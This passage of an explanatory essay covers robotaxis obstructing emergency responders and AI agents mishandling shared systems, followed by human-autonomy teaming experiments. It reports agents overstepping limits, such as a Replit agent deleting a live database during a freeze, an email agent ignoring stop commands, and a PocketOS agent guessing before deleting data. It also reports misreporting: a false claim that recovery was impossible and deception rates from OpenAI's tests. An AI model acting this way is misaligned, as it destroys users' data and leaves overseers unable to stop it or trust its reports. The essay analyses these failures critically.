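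Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in this explanation, and it also acknowledges that slow replies made things worse.

Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Extra staff can shorten a queue for remote help but can't help a car that has lost its connection, so the car needs to be able to get out of the way by itself. An earthquake or a large fire could cut off many cars at once, just when ambulances and fire engines need the streets.

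### A blocked ambulance and passed school buses

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a video in which the car inches forward without clearing the road. An officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then gets in and drives it away. Waymo said the car had immediately started a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer had helped.

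The two accounts are compatible, because a U-turn may be a reasonable way to leave but can block more of the road than before while the car is making it. A human driver would have understood from the officer's face and gestures that any way out was acceptable, including over the kerb.

Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said that medics reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. The 57 seconds is the time the first help took to arrive, which may not be how long this ambulance was delayed. Luckritz also said that the service was raising its concerns with Waymo.

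TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March 2026 in which police officers or firefighters had to take control of a Waymo car during an emergency. In June, an officer moved one to let responders through to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025, and the company recalled its software that December to fix the problem. The violations continued, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

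In one of these cases, a remote worker reportedly told the car to proceed. If so, involving a person caused the error it was meant to prevent. A remote worker sees the street through the car's cameras and may concentrate on the question the car has sent, while a driver at the scene could also look at the children on the pavement or at the bus driver. Because this rule is so strict, it would be safer for the car to stay put whenever its own sensors detected flashing red lights, whatever the worker replied.

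### The regulators' response

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". He expected developers to present solutions at meetings the agency would schedule by the end of the month.

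The letter created no new obligation. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that it set no performance standard and named no company. A week later, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, and Waymo declined to comment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*.

NHTSA was also trying to get more of these cars on the road. Its press release accompanying the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, lists proposals to relax vehicle standards and make exemptions easier to obtain. On 30 July the agency announced that it was working on its first new federal guidance for driverless cars since 2017. The guidance is meant to cover emergency responders, remote assistance and what cars do after a crash.

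A California law whose main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026 lets emergency officials send a driverless-car company a geofencing message, which marks out an area. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. It must also staff a dedicated emergency telephone line and fit each car with a two-way voice link. Texas' new rules require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

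In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill that would apply similar requirements nationally. According to Fischer, it would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and comply with a geofence notice within two minutes. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how cars must support emergency workers, and could impose civil penalties on companies that did not comply.

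The time limits suit some emergencies better than others. A large fire lasts for hours, so two minutes is fast enough to keep most cars away. In Austin, medics arrived within 57 seconds. Even if an official had sent a geofence notice as soon as the first call came in, the company could have met the two-minute limit and still left a car in the ambulance's path. The 30-second limit on answering the telephone also does not guarantee how soon the car will move. For the first few minutes of an emergency, the car has to recognise an ambulance and get out of its way without help.

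Training emergency workers is another approach. In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2025), Trefz, Ivie and colleagues catalogued companies' plans for dealing with police and firefighters and developed a guide for Texas. Such a guide can save time, for example by explaining how to contact the company. But several companies started or stopped operating in Texas during the 20-month project, and the researchers warn that some of their information may already be out of date. Officers may also have to relearn the procedures whenever a company changes its cars.

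### Low crash rates and poor cooperation

The best available figures suggest that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had earlier analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Waymo employees worked on both studies, so neither is fully independent, but insurance claims come from people outside the company who have a reason to report damage.

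These results are compatible with everything in NHTSA's letter. Blocking an ambulance for two minutes is not a crash, so it does not affect the crash rate. If a patient died because of the delay, the death would not be counted as a traffic death.

Emergencies also make up so little of a car's driving that they barely affect an average. If a share *q* of all miles is near an emergency scene, and the crash rate there is *k* times the rate elsewhere, then:

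overall crash rate = rate elsewhere × (1 − *q* + *q* × *k*)

A company's cars could be far more likely to crash at emergency scenes than elsewhere, and the company could still report an excellent overall safety record. If one mile in 10,000 is near an emergency and the cars are 100 times as likely to crash there, the overall crash rate rises by only about 1 per cent.

A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will avoid some collisions, but it will also stop more often in front of fire engines.

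The City of Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars, which Trefz and colleagues include in their review. Such counts can include blocked roads and ignored hand signals that never appear in crash statistics, but only if someone reports them, and people probably report more after a well-publicised case. Counts also can't be converted to rates without the number of miles driven or emergencies encountered, so a rise could mean that the cars are performing worse, that there are more of them, or that people are paying more attention. A count may also give incidents of different severity equal weight, such as a blocked lane at midnight and a blocked ambulance.

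A better measure would start from the emergencies, combining dispatch records of when each ambulance set off and arrived with company data on where driverless cars were. This could show how often and for how long driverless cars were in the way, compared with ordinary cars on the same streets. Human drivers block ambulances too, so without that comparison nobody can say how much worse driverless cars are.

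## AI agents working in shared computer systems

A stationary robotaxi can wait for a remote worker to answer its question. An AI agent could also stop and ask its user a question in ordinary language, but it may guess and continue instead.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that these tools let it search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. The model reads the user's request, issues a command, reads the result, and then issues the next command. It repeats this until it writes a final report, which may be all the user reads.

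Coordination with the user can fail at four points:

1. **Reading the instruction**, including any limits the user has set.
2. **Judging its scope**, meaning which files, accounts or machines it covers.
3. **Asking** before a step that is hard or impossible to undo.
4. **Reporting** what the agent did and what state it left things in.

The agent's peers also include people who never gave it an instruction, such as customers whose bookings are in a database it can change.

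### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted and the agent wrote the software. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database.

According to SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody was to change the software. He had also given "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS", but it is unclear whether these were about the freeze, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him on them just after describing a different complaint, that the agent had invented 4,000 records of fictional people. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands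 that destroyed the data. When Lemkin asked about recovery, it replied that restoring an earlier version was impossible. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he reported that the restoration had worked.

In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development" had deleted live data. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to LatestLY, he also said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation.

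Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app. Both accounts point to this weakness. Lemkin hadn't realised that the database was shared, so he didn't know the agent could reach live data while working on a draft.

Lemkin called the false answer about recovery a lie, while Masad attributed it to missing documentation. Masad's explanation is plausible because language models can produce confident false statements about things they have no information on. But Lemkin could also have checked the answer. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said the rollback feature covered database changes.

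The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but it generated this explanation afterwards, in response to the user's questions, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command. The public evidence is mostly posts by the two men and screenshots of the agent's messages, which is much weaker than a flight recorder and an official report.

Replit made several changes:

- **Separate databases:** It began testing the separation soon afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't modify the original. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version only when the user publishes the app and approves them.
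- **Planning without changes:** In September 2025, Replit (2025) introduced Plan mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without it altering the app's code or data.
- **Better information about recovery:** Masad said the company would make the agent search Replit's documentation.

The first change is the most reliable because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction. A freeze announced in a chat message works only if the agent complies, and Lemkin reported that the agent broke another freeze on 20 July. SaaStr welcomed Plan mode in its account but doubted that it enforces a freeze.

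### A swapped file and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev overruled sound advice from an AI agent. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a record of the equipment it manages in a "state file".

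1. Claude recommended keeping the new site separate from an existing course platform. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing equipment as missing and began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list and stopped the process.
3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
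4. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The old state file listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

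This closely resembles a mode error, because the command removed the live platform under one state file when it would have removed only duplicates under another. Claude had announced the command and explained why it was running it, but had not pointed out that the list of things to delete had changed. Grigorev could have seen this by reviewing Terraform's plan, and he blames himself for delegating that check. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

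The same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. The condensed version left out her instruction.

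The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the deletions continued. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer to stop it. She and the agent had lost an essential part of their common ground, and she had no sign of this until the agent acted. The failure of her stop messages was a separate problem with directability.

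An agent can limit the damage from a mistake by reporting it accurately. Claude accidentally deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. Baude came back from lunch to a message in which Claude listed what it had deleted, said the files were "not restored" and asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox. He recovered them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

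### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

Researchers usually test whether models ask for clarification by taking a clear programming task and making it vague. For *HumanEvalComm*, published in 2025, Jie Wu and Fatemeh Fard altered 164 standard problems so that they were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. In more than 60 per cent of responses, the models wrote code instead of asking a question. Most of the models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

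In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on a more realistic task, fixing software faults. They shortened real fault reports, leaving out important details, and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Interaction with the user improved results on the vague reports by up to 74 per cent, but the models had difficulty telling vague reports from complete ones, so they often failed to detect that they needed more information.

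One way to handle unclear requests is to have a separate component check for them and ask for clarification. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which one model checks whether a request is clear and, if it isn't, another writes clarifying questions.

Newer tests examine agents' questions more closely. *ClarEval* (2026) replaces exact terms in programming problems with vague ones, such as "special number", and instructs the agent to ask about anything ambiguous. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client before building software. The test scores the agent's knowledge of the requirements separately from whether the software works, so evaluators can tell if the agent failed to ask about the requirements or had trouble building the software.

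Both tests explicitly tell the agent to seek clarification, so they show how well it asks when prompted, not whether it would ask on its own. Their questions also come at or near the start of the task, whereas Grigorev's original request was clear enough and a question became necessary only midway through, after the state file changed.

How much an agent should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Asking is worthwhile when:

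chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If a mistake would take five minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when it is more than 40 per cent likely to be wrong. If the mistake would take 24 hours to undo, as Grigorev's did, the threshold falls to about 0.14 per cent. An agent that used the same threshold in both cases would either interrupt the user too often or delete things too readily.

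An agent can also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In a later message, quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a test environment. Some rental companies then couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect cars.

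### Do their reports match their actions?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published the results of tests for what it called deception, which included claiming to have finished work the model had not done. On coding tasks designed to be difficult or impossible to complete honestly, 47.4 per cent of responses from its earlier model o3 were deceptive, compared with 16.5 per cent from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rates were 4.8 per cent for o3 and 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

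The first pair of figures comes from tasks chosen to provoke false claims, so it doesn't measure how often a coding agent misreports ordinary work. The second pair covers all kinds of conversation, most of which involve no irreversible action. Both are a company's own results for models that newer ones have since replaced. The figures suggest that developers can substantially reduce false reports, but that a user still shouldn't treat a report as proof that the work was done.

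### Groups of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of such systems at work and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. Human annotators agreed closely on how to classify the failures.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a breakdown in which about 37 per cent of failures came from misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring one another or working from conflicting assumptions. About 42 per cent came from how people had specified and designed the system, and the rest from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. A later version of the study, with more than 1,600 records, put misalignment at about 32 per cent. These percentages are shares of the failures found, not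 the chance that a group of agents will fail.

In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent had read in the service's documentation that logging in required a telephone number, but it tried the email address anyway. The two agents exchanged messages throughout, but the second agent never mentioned the requirement, and the supervisor never asked why the login kept failing.

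Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, but recent work gives this prediction some support. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that clear roles and procedures reduce design failures but that misalignment persists. Even agents that exchange messages successfully often fail to combine the information each one holds. *ToMAS* also cites evidence that simpler systems generally do better than groups of agents for the same cost and computing power.

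Two classifications from October 2026 add to the list of failures but do not measure how common they are. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose members hold private information, and relies largely on automated analysis that may have missed some failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It has the same limitation as accident reports, because groups that reached the right answer may have miscommunicated in the same ways.

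### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

All three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with automation surprises were present when Grigorev lost his platform. Claude replaced the state file without being specifically told to, Grigorev did not fully understand what the next command would delete, and he got no clear warning that what it would delete had changed. Yue, like the crews in Woods and Sarter's studies, discovered the problem from what the machine was doing.

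Software actions can often be reversed, unlike a crash. Lemkin, Grigorev and Baude all got their data back. But recovery depends on having a copy that the agent's commands can't reach. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic backups, and the PocketOS agent deleted the company's backups in the same nine-second operation. An agent can also usually pause with little disruption, unlike an aircraft on approach.

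Anyone can give an AI agent access to a live database without training, whereas airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and practise emergencies in simulators. But lack of expertise does not fully explain the accidents, because Grigorev is an engineer who teaches courses on data systems and Yue works on AI safety.

Instructions in ordinary language are easier to give but less exact. On the A320 at Strasbourg, "33" had one exact meaning in each mode, whereas the meaning of "delete the duplicates" depends on which items the agent identifies as duplicates, and a model may act differently on the same words another time. But an agent can also use language to prevent such a mistake, which the A320's panel could not do. Before running the destroy command, Claude could have listed the course database among the items it was about to delete and asked Grigorev whether it was a duplicate.

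## Experiments on anticipating what a teammate needs to know

Members of a good human team often volunteer the kind of warning that Grigorev needed, especially when everyone is busy.

In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty studied how members of naval teams anticipate one another's need for information. Each team had a tactical action officer and four staff, who worked in a simulation of a warship's combat information centre. The researchers trained some teams to recognise signs of stress in one another and to send information before a colleague had to ask for it. The trained teams performed better than the untrained ones and sent more information for each request they made.

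Volunteering information helps because asking for it takes effort. The person who needs it has to stop, write or speak, and wait, and may not get round to asking when overloaded.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) report in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people and machines working together, that human teams generally do better when their members volunteer information. High-performing teams ask fewer questions but still get all the information they need. These comparisons can't establish whether volunteering information improves performance or the reverse, since a team that is already keeping up with its work has more time to volunteer information. Entin and Serfaty's experiment is stronger evidence because they chose which teams to train. But the training changed several habits at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from volunteering information.

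### The anticipation ratio

Researchers can summarise a team's habits in a single number:

anticipation ratio = pieces of information sent ÷ pieces of information requested

Suppose that two teams each need 48 pieces of information during a mission, and that every request gets one answer:

- Members of Team A request 16 pieces and volunteer the other 32. They send 48 in all, so the ratio is 48 ÷ 16 = 3. Requests and information together come to 64 messages.
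- Members of Team B request all 48. The ratio is 48 ÷ 48 = 1, and the team needs 96 messages.

If every request gets an answer, the share of information that people volunteered is 1 − 1/ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore means that nobody volunteered anything, and Team A's share is two-thirds.

The ratio is easy to inflate. If Team B's members sent 96 useless updates on top of their answers, they would also reach 3, because (48 + 96) ÷ 48 = 3. The ratio would also rise if people stopped asking because they had given up on getting a reply. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of research on operating ships remotely, does not treat message frequency alone as evidence of how well a team thinks together. It counts a message as evidence only if the message concerns the task, somebody takes it up, and it changes what the team understands or plans.

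### A cognitive model as the pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe experiments in which software took the place of one member of a three-person team. The team flies a simulated drone and photographs targets on the ground. Its members communicate only by text chat, and each has a different job:

- The **navigator** plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point on it.
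- The **pilot** controls the drone's heading, altitude and speed.
- The **photographer** operates the camera and needs the drone at a suitable altitude and speed for each picture.

The messages should follow the same order for every target. The navigator tells the pilot about the target and its limits. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and speed. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough for the team to move on.

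Timing matters because chat is slow. In an earlier experiment with the simulator, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text message. A pilot who has to ask for the next altitude limit waits through two of these delays, or about 21 seconds, plus typing time. If the navigator sends the limit well before the pilot needs it, the pilot doesn't have to wait.

The software pilot was a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people perceive, remember and make decisions. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it from about 2,400 if-then rules and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Before the model worked with people, the laboratory tested it 120 times with simple software agents in the other two roles. In these tests, the model averaged 889 points out of 1,000 for its flying, well above the average for human novices.

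Thirty teams then flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. The navigator and photographer were always volunteers new to the task. The pilot was another novice in ten teams, the cognitive model in ten, and an experienced member of the research staff in the other ten. The staff member followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right moments, to show what a very good artificial pilot might achieve.

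| Average result | Novice pilot | Cognitive model | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Target efficiency, out of 1,000 | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 14.2, then 7.4 | 5.5, then 5.8 | 17.9, then 12.7 |
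| Repeated requests | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The team score combines the number of good photographs with penalties for missed targets and for time spent with a warning or alarm showing. Teams with the model scored slightly higher than novice human teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten teams per condition are too few to show that the two kinds of team performed equally well. Over the missions, teams with the expert improved, novice teams showed no clear change, and teams with the model got worse.

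For target efficiency, teams lose one point for every second they spend within range of a target and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The model's teams did clearly worse than the novice teams, by 46 points per target. If both had equally many bad or missed photographs, the model's teams would have spent 46 more seconds at each target. Work at the target is the part of the task that depends most on combining three people's information quickly.

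The researchers also introduced unexpected events, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. A team's odds of dealing with one successfully were about four times as high with the expert as with a novice, and about seven times as high with the expert as with the model. Teams with the model dealt with fewer events than teams with a novice, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The model's own score fell from 889 in the tests with software agents to 608 with people. Its results with people also varied about three times as much between teams as the novices' did. Cooke and colleagues had predicted that it would do better alone than as a team player.

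### Who pushed and who pulled

Two observers classified the chat messages. The model's teams sent the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often. Questions about what others were doing became less frequent between the first and last missions in the all-human teams, but not in the model's teams. Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the model asked for information more than they volunteered it, and that their coordination had not matured.

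The published counts support only part of this. The model's teams asked far fewer questions about one another's status than the other teams, even in the last mission. Dividing each condition's number of status updates by the average of its first and last question counts gives about 2.6 for the model, 1.8 for the novices and 1.7 for the expert. By this crude version of the anticipation ratio, the model's teams anticipated best, but nothing else in the results suggests that they did. They may have asked few questions because people didn't find it useful to chat with the model. The low number of updates and the repeated requests are better evidence of a problem.

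The expert's teams also asked more questions than the novice teams in both the first and last missions. The expert's script included well-timed questions, which can prompt a navigator to send information before the pilot needs it. The conditions therefore differed partly in when people asked questions, as well as in how often they volunteered information.

### What else differed between the pilots

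It would be easy to conclude that the model's teams were slow at targets because the model failed to anticipate what its teammates needed. But the model differed from a human pilot in several other ways:

- **It flew less well.** Its individual score was 157 points below the novices'. A pilot who drifts off course or triggers alarms delays the photographer however well everyone communicates.
- **It understood less.** The researchers gave participants message templates because the model couldn't cope with the full range of things people typed. Those participants had less freedom to explain a problem in their own words.
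- **It sometimes stopped responding.** This happened in four of its teams' 50 missions, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically.

The comparison between expert and novice pilots is confounded too. The experts communicated better, but they also knew the task and flew more accurately.

The experiment shows that replacing a novice with this particular model slowed work at the targets, but not how much of the delay better anticipation would have removed. A convincing test would keep the software pilot's flying skill and command of language the same in every team and vary only whether it volunteered information.

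### Teams that only believed the pilot was artificial

People may also behave differently simply because they think a teammate is a machine. In a separate experiment, Cooke and colleagues assigned a human novice as pilot in each of 20 teams. They told the navigators and photographers in ten teams that the pilot was a computer, and those in the other ten that the pilot was a person at another location. Each team flew five missions.

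Merely hearing that the pilot was artificial had little visible effect on team performance. Average scores were about 256 for teams that had heard this and 259 for the others. However, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers in the "artificial" teams later said they had suspected that the pilot was human. They were asked about this directly, which may have put the idea into some people's heads. If most of them did doubt the story during the missions, the experiment was a weak test of how the belief affects performance.

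Participants who had heard that the pilot was a computer were more likely to call it a good team member and to want it on their team again. They also made more suggestions to teammates (696, against 511 in the other teams), though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues think people may have felt a greater need to control a machine. Teams that made more suggestions did worse at the targets, perhaps because struggling teams had more to suggest.

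The same laboratory has published figures for how predictable communication was in two of these teams, each chosen as an example. The figure was 46 per cent for the team whose pilot was described as human and 77.6 per cent for the team whose pilot was described as artificial. To calculate it, researchers record who sends a message in each minute of a mission and look for patterns that recur. The percentage is the share of those recurrences that form part of a longer repeated sequence. Cooke and colleagues compared all 20 teams on a similar measure and found no significant difference between those told the pilot was human and those told it was artificial. If the description had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one they found about 23 per cent of the time.

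In both groups, status updates became more frequent as the missions went on, and questions about others' status appeared to become less so. This fits the idea that teams learn with experience to share information without being asked, whatever they believe about the pilot.

### Pushing and trust when equipment fails

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined whether people trust a teammate more when it volunteers useful information. They studied 30 teams in the drone simulator. An experimenter in another room posed as an AI pilot and followed a script, so that every team faced the same malfunctions.

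The first of the five missions was routine. In the other four, displays lost flight data, messages stopped getting through in one direction, or the pilot misbehaved. In one failure, the pilot flew towards an enemy position while sending deceptive replies. After the first and fifth missions, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in each teammate.

The human members volunteered more information once the failures began. Navigators volunteered the most, especially to the pilot, who often needed directions that only they could give. Trust in the pilot fell, but the results for trust between the two humans are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it increased under the failures, but according to the results section, navigators trusted photographers more during the routine mission.

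The failures always came after the routine mission, so practice may explain some of the extra pushing. The teams in the belief experiment also sent more updates as they gained experience.

In the master's thesis *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, Bhatti (2021) analysed the same data in more detail. Bhatti illustrates anticipatory pushing with two people moving a couch, where the one facing forwards warns the other about a wall. Bhatti predicted that the more information a person volunteered, the more the recipient would trust them.

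The simple correlations did not support this. During failures, the correlation was 0.06 for information from navigator to photographer and 0.17 in the other direction, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither was statistically significant. A further analysis linked a moderate amount of pushing to higher trust during the failures, but the whole model explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in trust. Bhatti also selected variables by how well they fit the data, which can pick up chance patterns, so a new experiment would be needed to confirm the result.

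The pilot in this study never volunteered information to either teammate, so the experiment did not test whether a machine earns trust by doing so, which is what a designer would most like to know. Even between the humans, it is uncertain whether volunteering information builds trust, because people may volunteer more to someone they already trust.

Bhatti cites earlier research in which human team members stopped volunteering information when their artificial teammate stopped. If that holds more widely, a machine that only answers questions could make its human teammates less forthcoming with each other.

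A related experiment at the same laboratory shows that pressure can change the anticipation ratio. Twenty-two teams flew ten missions, again with an experimenter posing as an AI pilot. In the best-performing group, members pushed 1.18 messages a minute in normal flight and 2.04 when the pilot malfunctioned. Their requests also rose, from 0.81 to 1.63 a minute, so the ratio of pushes to pulls fell from about 1.46 to 1.25, even though these teams handled the malfunctions best.

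Entin and Serfaty's results might suggest a higher ratio under pressure, but the kind of pressure may explain the difference. Teammates can predict each other's needs when familiar work speeds up, but a new fault creates needs that nobody could have predicted, and asking is often the only way to discover them. The comparison can't show that the extra messages caused the success, because the researchers had grouped the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required exchanging information.

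### The cost of speaking up

Every message takes some of the recipient's attention. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zachary Hambrick had people work through a fixed sequence of steps on a computer and briefly interrupted them. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions of about 4.4 seconds tripled it. Pilots who miss a checklist step after a controller's call may have lost their place in the same way.

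A message can also be badly timed. Cooke and colleagues describe a typical coordination problem in which the pilot asks for the next waypoint just as the navigator is sending it. The navigator has tried to anticipate the pilot's need, but the pilot has already taken the time to ask and must now sort out a redundant exchange.

Too many unnecessary messages also make people ignore the necessary ones. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, participants worked on another task while alarms sounded. Different groups knew that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their alarms would be genuine. Most people responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were genuine, so when only 25 per cent were genuine, they ignored most alarms, including genuine ones.

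Accurate alarms can also drown one another out, as they may have done on Air France 447.

### When to interrupt

A machine that volunteers information needs some way to weigh these costs. A simple rule is to speak when:

probability that the peer needs the information × benefit if they do > cost of interrupting

This mirrors the rule for when an AI agent should ask its user a question. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz used a more developed form of the calculation for a program that read a person's email and could help schedule meetings. The program compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking whether the person wanted help, and going ahead without asking.

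For example, suppose the altitude limit at the next target has just changed. The navigator has the new limit, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the pilot doesn't. A pilot without it will lose 60 seconds circling back. Reading a message with the new limit would take 8 seconds of the pilot's attention.

expected benefit = 0.5 × 60 = 30 seconds, which is more than 8

The navigator should send the message. Now suppose the pilot is dealing with an engine alarm, and a distraction would cause a 40-second delay. The expected benefit is still 30 seconds, so the navigator should wait until the alarm is over to send the message, provided it will still arrive in time to be useful.

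Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the lowest probability at which speaking is worthwhile. This threshold is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 per cent, when the pilot is free, and 40 ÷ 60, or about 67 per cent, during the alarm. As with an AI agent's questions, no fixed threshold suits both situations.

The benefit should include only what the message adds. If the pilot would notice the new limit on a display a few seconds later, the message saves a few seconds at most. The machine also needs some record of what the pilot already knows, which is part of their common ground. It could build this record from simple evidence, such as whether anyone has sent the new limit and whether the pilot has acknowledged it.

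Applied to one message at a time, the rule has a serious weakness. Consider an alert for a fault that would cost ten minutes, or 600 seconds, but is present only 5 per cent of the times the alert sounds. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds, so the alert passes the test whenever an interruption costs 8. But 19 out of 20 of these alerts are unnecessary. If people come to respond to only one in 20, as the results of Bliss and colleagues suggest they might, the formula needs another term:

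probability of need × probability that the peer responds × benefit > cost of interrupting

The expected benefit is now 0.05 × 0.05 × 600 = 1.5 seconds, well below the time each alert takes. Each alert looked worthwhile by itself, but together they made the system almost useless. Making the alerts more accurate increases both the share that are needed and people's reason to respond to them.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and a real machine would have to estimate them. Errors in the estimates matter most when the possible loss is very large, because even a tiny probability of disaster can justify almost any interruption. This is one reason to reserve the loudest alarms for a few conditions that a machine can detect reliably.

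### Language models as teammates

The cognitive model in the drone experiments required people to write in set phrases. Language models can handle ordinary chat, so researchers can now use them to test when a machine should speak, with less interference from misunderstood messages.

Kevin Pu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with programmers in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025). Eighteen people each worked with three versions of an assistant built on a language model. One version responded only to requests. Another also offered unprompted help based on what the person was doing in the code editor. The third did this too, but it also showed where in the code it was working and kept its messages next to the relevant lines.

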